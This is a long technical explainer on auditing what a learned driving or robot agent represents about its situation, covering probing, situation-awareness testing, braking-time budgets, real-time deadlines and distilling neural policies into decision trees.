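# Auditing what a learned agent takes its situation to be when time is short

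## What a situation model is and what an audit of it can establish

A learned agent is a program that acts on its surroundings in ways it acquired through training, rather than by following rules that somebody wrote. Neural networks that drive cars or move robot arms are typical examples. Such a network often has to respond to things that no single sensor reading shows, such as an object that has just passed out of view, so the numbers inside it must carry some picture of what is going on, which it also acquired through training. In an audit, auditors check what the agent represents about its circumstances, and whether it acts on that, against a stated requirement. They can do this before the agent goes into service, while it operates, or after something has gone wrong.

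### One car and one cyclist

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A cyclist 12 metres ahead is riding at 4 metres per second in a cycle lane that runs behind a parked van and rejoins the road just past it. The van blocks the car's camera from seeing the cyclist for about a second.

The car's computer makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, an interval called the control cycle. It bases each decision on the observation history, which consists of the camera frames and speed readings up to that moment. The network turns this history into a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations, and uses them to compute an action, such as braking at 3 m/s². The policy is the function from history to action. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Cognitive Situation Management*, Salfinger gives the textbook version, in which a policy maps states of the environment to actions, and remarks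 that research on reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward) has mostly taken the description of the state as given. On a real street, the car receives only camera frames and speed readings, never the true state.

The length of the history a policy receives limits what an audit can find. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated driving policies at ten time steps a second. The reward-trained policy took in a single step, and the policy trained to imitate human drivers took in five, about half a second. A cyclist hidden for a full second would drop out of either history, and no auditor could then find the cyclist in the activations unless the network keeps its own memory.

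Some newer policies are vision-language-action models, which take images and a text instruction and output robot or vehicle motions, sometimes with written reasoning. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) studies how well such models register speed. One model in the study, the driving model Alpamayo-1.5, produces text through a language pathway and actions through a separate component, the "action expert", so what an auditor learns from its text may not hold for its steering.

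### Situation model and world model

The situation model is what the agent's internal state represents about its present circumstances: which objects are there, what they are doing, how far the task has got. In the example it might hold that there is a cyclist 12 metres ahead, behind the van, moving at 4 m/s. A world model is a model of how the environment changes, including in response to actions. It would answer another sort of question, such as what becomes of the gap if the car brakes. At constant speed the gap shrinks to 6 metres within a second, while braking at 3 m/s² leaves 7.5 metres. An agent could represent the cyclist perfectly well and have no means of working out either figure. (There is a theorem to the effect that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model; it belongs with the tests of whether an agent acts on what it represents.)

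The literature does not consistently distinguish situation models from world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the transition from a state and an action to the next state as the core of a world model, but notes that computer-vision researchers often call video generators world models and judge them by how the frames look. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) offers clearer terms by separating observation, state and dynamics. In those terms, a situation model is an estimate of the state, and a world model adds the dynamics.

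A situation model can also leave out some details of the street, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a drawer will open. An internal state can leave out the texture of the wood but must keep track of the latch.

Psychologists who study pilots and soldiers met this problem long before neural networks were trained to drive. Most people start from Endsley's definition, which the National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998) sets out along with eight rivals. It has three levels. Perceiving means picking out the elements that matter, such as a cyclist and a van. Comprehending means working out what they mean together for the task. For example, the cycle lane ends past the van, so the cyclist is about to enter the car's path. Projecting means predicting where the cyclist will be in two seconds. Not everyone found the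 scheme useful, and Sarter and Woods, who wrote one of the rival definitions, call situation awareness just a label for a variety of cognitive activities. For machines, the levels serve best as a checklist. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) turns them into engineering requirements for software that supports air traffic controllers, and states that the term "situation awareness" does not imply experience.

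The evidence that a network's activations might contain these levels is weaker for the higher ones. The evidence for perceiving is fairly direct, since researchers have read vehicles' positions and the car's own speed out of driving networks, with mixed accuracy. The evidence for comprehending is less direct. Salfinger describes an analysis of an agent that learned to play Atari video games, in which game states lay close together in the last internal layer more because they were worth similar scores than because they looked alike. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a driving policy's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road contain early cues of failure.

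Projecting is the hardest to establish. Jeon and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a property of the situation from the network's activations, to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The probes did better on the activations than on the raw input, though mostly for simple movements such as driving straight. But a probe may forecast accurately using only information about the present. Winter and colleagues found that assuming a car will keep its current speed predicts its speed three seconds later with an average error of 4.1 km/h. Even if the network does forecast the cyclist's position, that is not enough for a world model unless the network can also compute how the forecast would change under a different action.

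### The formal picture

Write s for the true state of the street, h for the activations that the network computes from the observation history, and φ(s) for the property the auditor cares about, here the gap in metres. A decoder g is a function that takes activations and returns a value. The auditor looks for one with

g(h) ≈ φ(s)

across many situations in which some independent record, such as a simulator's log, supplies φ(s). In the example φ(s) is 12, and a decoder that returns 11.6 is off by 0.4 metres. A probe is such a decoder, fitted to data. The usual kind is linear, g(h) = w·h + b. Jeon and colleagues' policies hold 128 activations for each vehicle at the layer they altered, so a linear probe there multiplies each of the 128 by a weight, adds them up and adds a constant.

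This looks almost too easy, and without further conditions it is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out what the conditions should be. (Their "world model" requires no ability to simulate the effects of actions, so in the vocabulary above it is a situation model.) They start from a world W. An observation function α, the camera in our case, turns the world into input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns input into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns activations into output. A modelling function φ₁ maps the world to a simplified description. The activations contain a model of the world if

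φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Measuring the gap with a tape gives the same answer as running the camera and the network and decoding the result.

The equation alone excludes nothing, because it holds for any g if φ₁ is defined as whatever g outputs. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the investigator fixes beforehand. For g, these are often linear functions. For φ₁, they may be properties that a person can describe and label, when the world is hard to describe mathematically. The restriction on g will affect auditors more. A decoder that is itself a large network could find the cyclist from traces of the image that survive in the activations, and its success would then be evidence about the decoder rather than the agent.

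To rule out cases that are true but uninteresting, a model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. Suppose the car's input were measured distances instead of pixels, such as 12.6 metres a tenth of a second ago and 12.0 metres now. The closing speed is the difference times ten, or 6 m/s, which is a linear function of the input. A linear probe that finds the closing speed in the activations has then found nothing that a linear probe could not get from the input. Jeon and colleagues allow for this by reporting how much better a probe does on the activations than the same kind of probe does on the raw input.

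A model counts as "emergent" only if no simple function of the network's output recovers it. One of the networks in Jeon and colleagues' study predicts the paths of many vehicles at once, a task that nearly forces it to represent other vehicles' future positions. Failing this condition, or the corresponding one for the input, is not a safety defect. A car that gets the closing speed straight from its input still has the closing speed, but the auditor has no grounds for saying that the network worked it out.

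The last conditions concern whether the network uses the model, since activations might hold a good model in one part while f₂ draws only on another. Li and colleagues call a model "causal" if its contents predict some varying aspect of the output, such as whether the car brakes, and "causally complete" if they determine the whole output, which is rare. Their standard case is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers found one activation that tracked the writer's sentiment. When they fixed it at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it produced positive text. A model may also be "local", meaning valid for only some states of the world, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local models. They also let all the equalities be approximate, so a network can roughly satisfy the definition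 and still run partly on brittle rules of thumb, as a well-studied network for the board game Othello does.

### Four claims

An audit can aim at any of four claims about the cyclist.

1. The information is present: a simple decoder recovers the gap from the activations better than chance or a fixed guess would.
2. It is accurate enough: the decoded gap stays within a stated error, in the situations that matter and early enough to be of use.
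3. The agent acts on it: change what the activations hold about the gap, and the braking changes as predicted.
4. A property holds for every input in a range: for every gap from 2 to 12 metres and every closing speed from 4 to 8 m/s, say, the car brakes at 3 m/s² or harder.

A model can contain information about a quantity without representing it accurately. Winter and colleagues decoded the car's own speed from three general vision-language models with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, compared with 10.5 km/h for always guessing the same mid-range speed. The models therefore contain information about speed, but it is not accurate enough if the error must be within 2 km/h.

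A situation model can also fail by registering a danger too late. In the imitation policy that Jeon and colleagues examined, the signal for a vehicle on a collision course became concentrated near the car only in the last ten steps, the final second before impact. Their reward-trained policy showed a similar pattern, though on far fewer collisions. In the cyclist example, the gap one second before contact is 6 metres and the closing speed is 6 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to bring the closing speed to zero, so if braking starts even one control cycle later, the car hits the bicycle unless it can brake harder.

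A probe can accurately read information from a network that the network doesn't use when it acts. Suppose a probe reads the gap ahead to within ten centimetres, but the part of the network that computes braking responds only to brake lights, because in training they nearly always came on first. The network would then fail to brake for a bicycle, which has no brake lights. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a similar problem in two vision-language-action models for robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The object named in the instruction could be decoded with essentially perfect accuracy, but the robots went for it unreliably. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. Some activations gave a probe the count but had no effect on the network's answer, while others changed the answer but gave the probe little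 information about the count.

A model sometimes uses the information that probes decode from it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removed the activation directions that probes used to decode a robot's movements from a vision-language-action model, and the robot then failed its tasks. This is good evidence that the model relied on those directions, though movements are very close to the model's output, and an estimate of a cyclist's position is much further from it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that robot models succeed more often when the instructed target is easier to decode, but states that this does not establish causality.

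Showing that an agent uses certain information does not guarantee how it will behave on every input. Jeon and colleagues altered the activations for one nearby vehicle to shift its predicted position, then checked whether the car's own plan moved. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reward-trained one and 40 of 64 for the path-predicting network. This supports the claim that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan, but in more than a third of cases the plan did not move. The researchers also read the plan with another probe and did not measure how the car then drove. Even a perfect score would cover only the cases they tried. A policy that fails to brake in 1% of situations will pass 300 randomly drawn tests about one time in twenty. A claim about every input needs formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers the whole range of inputs.

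However, such a proof may establish nothing about the situation model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without modeling anything. Each of the four claims gives more assurance about the agent than the one before it, but proving the last does not prove the other three.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Many of the checks give a yes-or-no result. For example, a runtime monitor, which is a program that watches the agent while it operates, either raises an alarm or doesn't. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm whenever the situation model's estimate of the gap is off by more than a metre, which happens in 100 of 10,000 decisions.

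| | Model faulty | Model sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 198 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,702 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of faulty cases that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that raise one, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 of 288, or 31%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.46. Averaging it over classes gives the macro-F1, which Winter and colleagues use for sorting speeds into stopped, slow and moderate. Guessing scores about 33% on that task. Their probes for another vehicle's speed, given five frames of video, scored between 29% and 50%, so for some of those models it is doubtful that the information is even present.

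Unlike the detection and false-positive rates, precision depends on how common faults are. If only 10 in 10,000 decisions are faulty, the same monitor catches 9 of them and raises about 200 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 4%. At ten decisions a second, a 2% false-positive rate means one false alarm every five seconds on average.

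## Stating what the agent must know and how much time there is to check it

An auditor must define faults before counting them. A one-metre error in the agent's estimate of the gap is a fault only if someone has decided that a metre matters. Someone must also decide how much error matters for every other property of the street, preferably before seeing how well the agent does. Psychologists developed a method for doing this with air traffic controllers and fighter pilots, and most of it applies to machines.

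### From decisions to properties

The method is goal-directed task analysis. Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements* ("SA" is situation awareness), describes it as starting from the goals an operator must accomplish, then finding the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. Endsley and Rodgers (1994) carried it out in full in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*. They replayed one or two real incidents to each of eight experienced controllers to prompt their memory, then interviewed them. Experts tend to generalize and leave things out, so the researchers also compared the interviews with seven videotaped simulations, then sent the draft back to all eight controllers.

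One branch of the result starts from the goal of keeping aircraft apart. A controller has to decide whether the vertical separation between two aircraft meets the limit. To do so, the controller needs to know the projected vertical distance along their routes, which depends on the current distance, each aircraft's altitude, the altitude the controller assigned to it, how fast it is climbing or descending, and how accurate the altitude reading is.

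Endsley and Rodgers deliberately ignored how a controller gets the information, whether by reading it off the radar screen, hearing it from a pilot or working it out. They also asked what controllers would ideally like to know, even if no equipment of the time supplied it.

A car with something in the road ahead must decide whether to brake now or carry on. To do this, it mainly needs to predict whether it will stop in time if it starts braking in the next control cycle. That depends on whether the object is in the car's path, how far away it is, how fast it and the car are moving, and how hard the tyres can brake on this surface.

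People who know the task have to list what a correct decision requires, because a neural network cannot be interviewed. The network may decide correctly without representing each item on the list. For example, its activations might hold the deceleration needed to stop in time without holding distance and speed separately. An auditor who tested only distance and speed would then fail a sound agent. It is better to test the projection first and, if it is wrong, use the simpler quantities to find out why.

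A common mistake is to list only what the sensors measure. For a car with a camera, a radar and wheel-speed sensors, the list becomes object positions, distances and speed, which all have a convenient reference signal. It leaves out whether the road is slippery and whether the cyclist who disappeared behind the van is still there, because none of these sensors measures either directly. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study of controllers' errors in which 14% involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% involved using the displayed data inappropriately, which they class as a failure of comprehension or projection. Networks may fail in different proportions from people, but a list of sensor readings would not cover the larger group of errors at all.

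The list should also include how long the agent must keep track of each property. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near collision between two airliners in which the controller knew the aircraft might conflict but became preoccupied with secondary tasks and stopped following the aircraft. One pilot's evasive manoeuvre injured 24 people. An agent that detects a cyclist but loses track of him a second later would pass a test of detection alone.

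### The freeze test

Once the list exists, the next step is to check whether the operator knows what is on it. Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, analysed the work of eight ship pilots and used the analysis to write questions for Endsley's freeze test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). There are other tests, and *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that operational testers have no single standard method.

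Endsley explains SAGAT in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation. The simulator's record supplies the right answers. An expert who can see everything answers the questions the computer cannot, such as some of those about what will happen next. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band, for instance within 10 mph of the true ground speed. The questions are also chosen at random, because people shift their attention to whatever they expect to be asked about, and may then seem more aware in one area while becoming less aware in another.

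The main worry about SAGAT has been that stopping people changes how they perform. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots over 90 simulated missions. Neither the stops nor the threat of one significantly changed how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down, though a study of six people could easily have missed a small effect. The worry mostly goes away with a neural network, because the auditor can stop the simulator, copy the activations and resume from exactly the same state. However, developers can still teach to the test if they know which properties the auditor will read and train the network on those.

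The 30 to 60 samples per question that Endsley found adequate for comparing design options are too few for an audit. Even 60 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, which is far too high for a question like "is there something in the road?"

When an agent gets a property wrong, the auditor also needs to know whether it could have got it right. Billings, in a commentary in the same volume, takes up Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could have with the information available. If the camera showed the cyclist but the network's activations don't represent him, the network needs more training or a different design. If none of the car's sensors could have picked him up, retraining won't help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

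For each property, the auditor records a tolerance, a source of ground truth and the time by which the agent must have the property right. SKYbrary's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, describes deriving tolerances from skilled operators, on the assumption that their awareness is by definition accurate enough for the job. The auditor can't assume this of a learned agent whose competence is in question. For a car, the auditor can instead derive tolerances from the physics of stopping.

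### Eleven control cycles

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

That leaves 40 − 18.75 = 21.25 metres, which the car covers in about 1.4 seconds. Suppose that actuation, the delay between the computer's command and full braking, takes 0.3 seconds. (An auditor would measure this on the actual car.) About 1.1 seconds remain, or 11 control cycles of 100 milliseconds. If the command goes out at the end of the eleventh cycle, the car stops 25 centimetres short of the obstacle.

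It is easy to leave out actuation time, since whoever writes the software may never work with the brakes. The budget then appears to be 14 cycles. A car that used all 14 would have only 14.5 metres left when the brakes took hold, and would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

The same calculations show how accurate the situation model must be. The car travels 1.5 metres each cycle, so overestimating the distance by 1.5 metres loses one cycle. Errors in speed matter more, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the agent estimates 15 m/s and the car is travelling at 16 m/s, only eight cycles remain. An underestimate of 5 km/h, about the average error that Winter and colleagues found, would leave seven. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², there would be four.

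Suppose the auditor accepts a distance estimate up to 1 metre too long and a speed estimate up to 0.5 m/s too low. In the worst combination, the obstacle is really 39 metres away and the car is doing 15.5 m/s. That leaves 0.92 seconds, or nine full cycles, and the entry for this decision might look like this:

| Property | Tolerance | Ground truth | Latest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object is in the car's path | Yes or no | Simulator log | End of cycle 9 |
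| Distance to the object | At most 1 m too long | Simulator log, or laser measurement on a test track | End of cycle 9 |
| Car's own speed | At most 0.5 m/s too low | Simulator log, or satellite positioning | End of cycle 9 |
| Surface allows braking at 6 m/s² | Yes or no | Test surface of known grip | Before the object appears |

The tolerances are one-sided because errors in the other direction make the car brake too early. Early braking is a nuisance and sometimes endangers whoever is behind, so it needs its own limit. The nine cycles also have to cover any checking. If a runtime monitor is used, the time it takes to catch a wrong estimate and hand over to a fallback (a simpler, trusted behaviour) comes out of those nine cycles.

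### Deadlines, and why the median misleads

A real-time system must produce results that are both correct and on time. Engineers classify its deadlines by what happens when the system misses one. Puschner (2024), in *Echtzeitsysteme* (German for "real-time systems"), calls a deadline soft if a late result still has some use, and hard if missing it may be catastrophic. Firm deadlines are in between, because a late result is worthless but not catastrophic. Bettati, in *CPSC-663 Real-Time Systems*, gives a more practical test: a deadline is hard if the designer must prove that the job never misses it.

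The deadline for the brake command is hard, but the deadline for any single 100-millisecond cycle is softer, because one late cycle uses up 1.5 metres and the car may have some to spare. Puschner adds that the environment determines deadlines, as the example shows. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the obstacle still at 40 metres, 0.03 seconds remain after actuation, which is less than one cycle. No monitor can help then, so the car must either detect obstacles from further away or drive more slowly.

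Developers often quote the median latency, the time that half of all decisions stay under. Suppose one agent always takes 90 milliseconds and another usually takes 50 but needs 600 for one decision in fifty. The second has a lower median and average, but if a slow decision comes just after the obstacle appears, more than half of the 11 cycles pass before it acts.

Variation of this kind is normal. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) timed eleven models and algorithms from a driving system and found that latency varied even when the input stayed the same. Models that produce actions one token (a small unit of output) at a time also take longer the more values they must output.

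For these reasons, benchmarks measure the slow end of the distribution. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a set of speed tests for driving hardware, scores safety-critical tasks by the latency that 99.9% of runs stay within. The designers didn't use a stricter percentile because it would need more samples, and they wanted a test that takes about a day rather than weeks. At ten decisions a second, 99.9% allows one slower decision every 100 seconds on average. With a 99% limit, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 11 consecutive decisions exceeds it, if slow decisions occur independently. They may well cluster, for instance when other programs compete for the same processor.

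Showing that a system never misses a hard deadline requires an upper bound on its worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take over all its inputs and all starting states of the hardware. A percentile is not enough. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that the longest measured time will generally underestimate the true maximum, because testers run only some of the possible cases. Testers also can't find the maximum by making every step as slow as possible. On one Motorola processor, fetching an instruction slowly sometimes made the whole program faster, because the delay kept the processor from starting work based on a wrong guess, which it would later have had to undo. Static analysis, which works from the program's code and a model of the hardware without running the program, can give a safe bound, though it is usually longer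 than the true worst case.

Cutting off late computations is a simpler way to limit delay, but it can make the situation model less accurate. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) tested driving workloads with deadlines of 80 to 100 milliseconds from input to output. Under one of the policies it compared, the system dropped any task that overran its share of the time, and later stages reused the data from the previous period. In the braking example, a distance that is one cycle old is 1.5 metres too long. The system would meet its deadline but exceed the 1-metre tolerance, so an auditor has to check how old the data is as well as how fast the system answers.

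### Weeks, milliseconds and days

An auditor has hours or weeks before deployment, and this is the only stage with enough time to support all four claims, from the presence of the information to a guarantee for every input in a range. The auditor can use a simulator to get the ground truth and to replay the agent's approach to the obstacle with its activations altered, and can run a proof overnight.

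During operation, the time available for checking is milliseconds to seconds, and there is usually no ground truth, since a car with a perfectly reliable second measurement of the distance would be using it to drive. A monitor can apply a decoder that the auditor validated earlier, which gives some evidence that the information is present at that moment, and it can compare the result with other sensors as an indirect check on accuracy. This gives only weak support to the claim that the agent acts on the information, because testing that means altering activations, which would be reckless in a moving car. Proving something new within 1.1 seconds is rarely realistic, but a program can quickly check whether the measured speed and distance lie inside the range that an earlier proof covers. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that a safety measure that adds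 delay can make a correct decision ineffective when milliseconds count.

After an event, investigators have days or longer. If the car stored its inputs and they have the same version of the network, they can recompute the activations and repeat the earlier tests on that case. Sometimes they have better ground truth than the car had, such as the measured position of the obstacle. They can then support the first three claims for that case. A single case can also refute a claim about every input, though it cannot establish one. If the obstacle was in view at 40 metres, the car was travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road, and it had sent no brake command by the end of the eleventh cycle, then a proof that the car always brakes in time either relied on a false assumption or did not cover that street.

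## Choosing between a rule-based design, a learned one and a mixture

An agent's design largely determines how hard it is to check, and an auditor who joins the project early enough can influence the design. At one extreme, engineers write the decision to brake as rules that anyone can read. At the other, a single network turns camera frames into brake commands, and the auditor has to look for the situation model in the network's activations. Most of the designs in between are meant to keep a network's accuracy while making at least part of the decision readable.

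### The case for readable rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand, rather than train a black box and explain it afterwards. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

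Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Her argument about explanations matters more to an auditor. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simple model agreed with the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, it gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Even a simple model that always agrees may use different information, such as the brake lights of the car ahead when the original uses the distance to that car.

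Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than others, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or distance. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results and correcting errors in the data. She admits that readable models take expert time and can pose hard computational problems. She also grants that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore stronger for a car's decision to brake, once the distance and speed are known, than for estimating the distance from a camera image.

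She proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. Hardly anyone could do this, because it would mean ruling out every interpretable model that somebody might think of. Her weaker proposal would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable methods were, which an auditor can ask for even without a law.

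### Two senses of "simulatable"

Rules are not always easy to follow, however. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. He notes that simulatability could refer to the work needed for one decision or to the size of the whole model.

Each branching point in a decision tree is a yes-or-no question, such as "is the distance below 24 metres?", and the answers lead to a leaf, which specifies an action. A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 leaves. If it is evenly balanced, a single decision needs at most nine of those questions. A network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and three possible actions has 56 weights, and every decision uses all of them. One decision is easier to follow in the tree, but the whole network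 is much shorter to write down. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

Which sense matters depends on the task. To find out why a car failed to brake, an investigator only has to follow one path through the tree. An auditor checking whether the car could ever fail to brake has to go through the whole tree, or have a program do it. Neither sense helps much during operation, since nobody can read nine questions in a 100-millisecond control cycle.

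Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. An auditor can easily check whether input 37 is above 0.2, but the answer is useless if they don't know what input 37 stands for.

### Turning a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried one such method on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright. After 200,000 runs, the resulting tree scored 104 out of 200. A three-node tree trained to imitate a neural network scored the full 200. Training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one, called distillation, is the usual way to get a readable policy.

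The obvious method, fitting a tree to recordings of what the network does, can lead to a series of mistakes, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. When the tree makes a mistake, it may reach a situation the network never encountered, so it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε in the situations the network visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T decisions. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 decisions, which is ten seconds of driving, that is up to 10 mistakes.

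Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Let the expert, here the network, drive, and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a student, here the tree, to these records.
3. Let the student drive, and record what the expert would have done in each situation the student gets into.
4. Add the new records to the old ones and fit a new student to all of them.
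5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the student that does best in validation.

The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the students visit and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the ten seconds of driving drops from 10 to 0.1. But if one missed brake command can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

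Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to deal with such moments. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, whereas VIPER weights each situation s by

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the expert expects from there on, Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action. VIPER resamples the recorded situations in proportion to their weights and fits the tree to the result.

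Suppose the car loses 100 points for a collision and 1 point for braking needlessly or a cycle late. On an empty road, the worst it can do is brake needlessly, so the weight is 1. In the last cycle in which it can still stop for an obstacle, the worst it can do is keep going, so the weight is about 100. That situation turns up about 100 times as often in the tree's training data as it would without the weighting. Five cycles earlier, the weight is only about 1, because the calculation assumes that the expert will brake in the next cycle. After deployment no expert takes over, so a tree that brakes late once may be late again. VIPER also calculates the weights from the network's estimates of reward, so if those estimates understate a danger, the weights will too.

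The weighting made the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. It needed only 127 for a score of 20. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that one can always compute which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

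A distilled tree can replace the network or merely explain it, and an auditor must know which the developer intends. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is an excellent result for a developer who deploys the tree. However, the original network did not have this fault, and the researchers could not tell whether it had others, so auditing the tree would have told a developer who deployed the network very little.

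### Forty thousand distilled policies

Testing how readable people find a policy takes time and money. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) instead measured how long a policy takes to compute one action and how many bytes its program occupies. These two measures match Lipton's two senses. They distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, which were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose questions combine several inputs) and small networks. About 35,000 of these were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

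The researchers first rewrote every policy as plain Python that runs one operation at a time. Software libraries hide operations and can run many at once, so without this step, policies of the same kind got almost the same readability score whatever their size.

Trees were more readable than networks when measured by the time for one decision, but networks could be more readable when measured by program size, as Lipton had argued. The kind of policy that gave the best compromise between readability and score depended on the task. It was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. Making policies simpler did not always lower their scores. On LunarLander it made no difference up to a point, and on Pong only fairly simple policies reached the pass mark.

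In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy receives 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen, and none of the distilled policies reached the pass mark. Pong has 20 numbers and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17, and some fairly readable policies passed on both. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability scores from each task's features. The number of state dimensions accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for decision time and 36% for program size, more than any other feature.

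This is a useful warning about high-dimensional tasks, but it doesn't give a threshold. The study covered 16 environments, only four of them Atari games, and its trees had at most a few hundred leaves. Small policies distilled in this way failed on Seaquest, but a larger tree or better-chosen inputs might have worked.

The researchers also timed formal verification. For each environment they generated 500 random questions of the form "can the policy take an action in this range when the situation is in that range?" They tested only networks and reported only the cases where the answer was no. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with network size, so a smaller network helps an auditor who wants a proof, even if nobody reads the weights.

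They left trees out because trees need different verification software, and they criticise Bastani and colleagues for comparing times from different tools. Bastani and colleagues timed how long it took to check how far the inputs to a Pong policy could change before its action changed. The check took less than 3 seconds per situation for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and was unfinished after an hour in the fifth. The criticism is fair if the times are meant to measure readability. But an auditor with a deadline may only need the check to be fast, whether the speed comes from the tree or the software.

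In the newer *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the original network scored 262 on average, the full tree 236, and a tree pruned to 32 leaves 206, just above the pass mark of 200 that Kohler and colleagues used. On harder tasks, the trees lost more of the network's score even before pruning. The network scored 8,898 on HalfCheetah and the tree 5,023, while on Walker2d, a walking robot, the scores were 3,917 and 1,815. The HalfCheetah tree would have easily passed Kohler and colleagues' mark of 3,000, so a policy can "solve" a task in this literature and still lose nearly half of the original's score.

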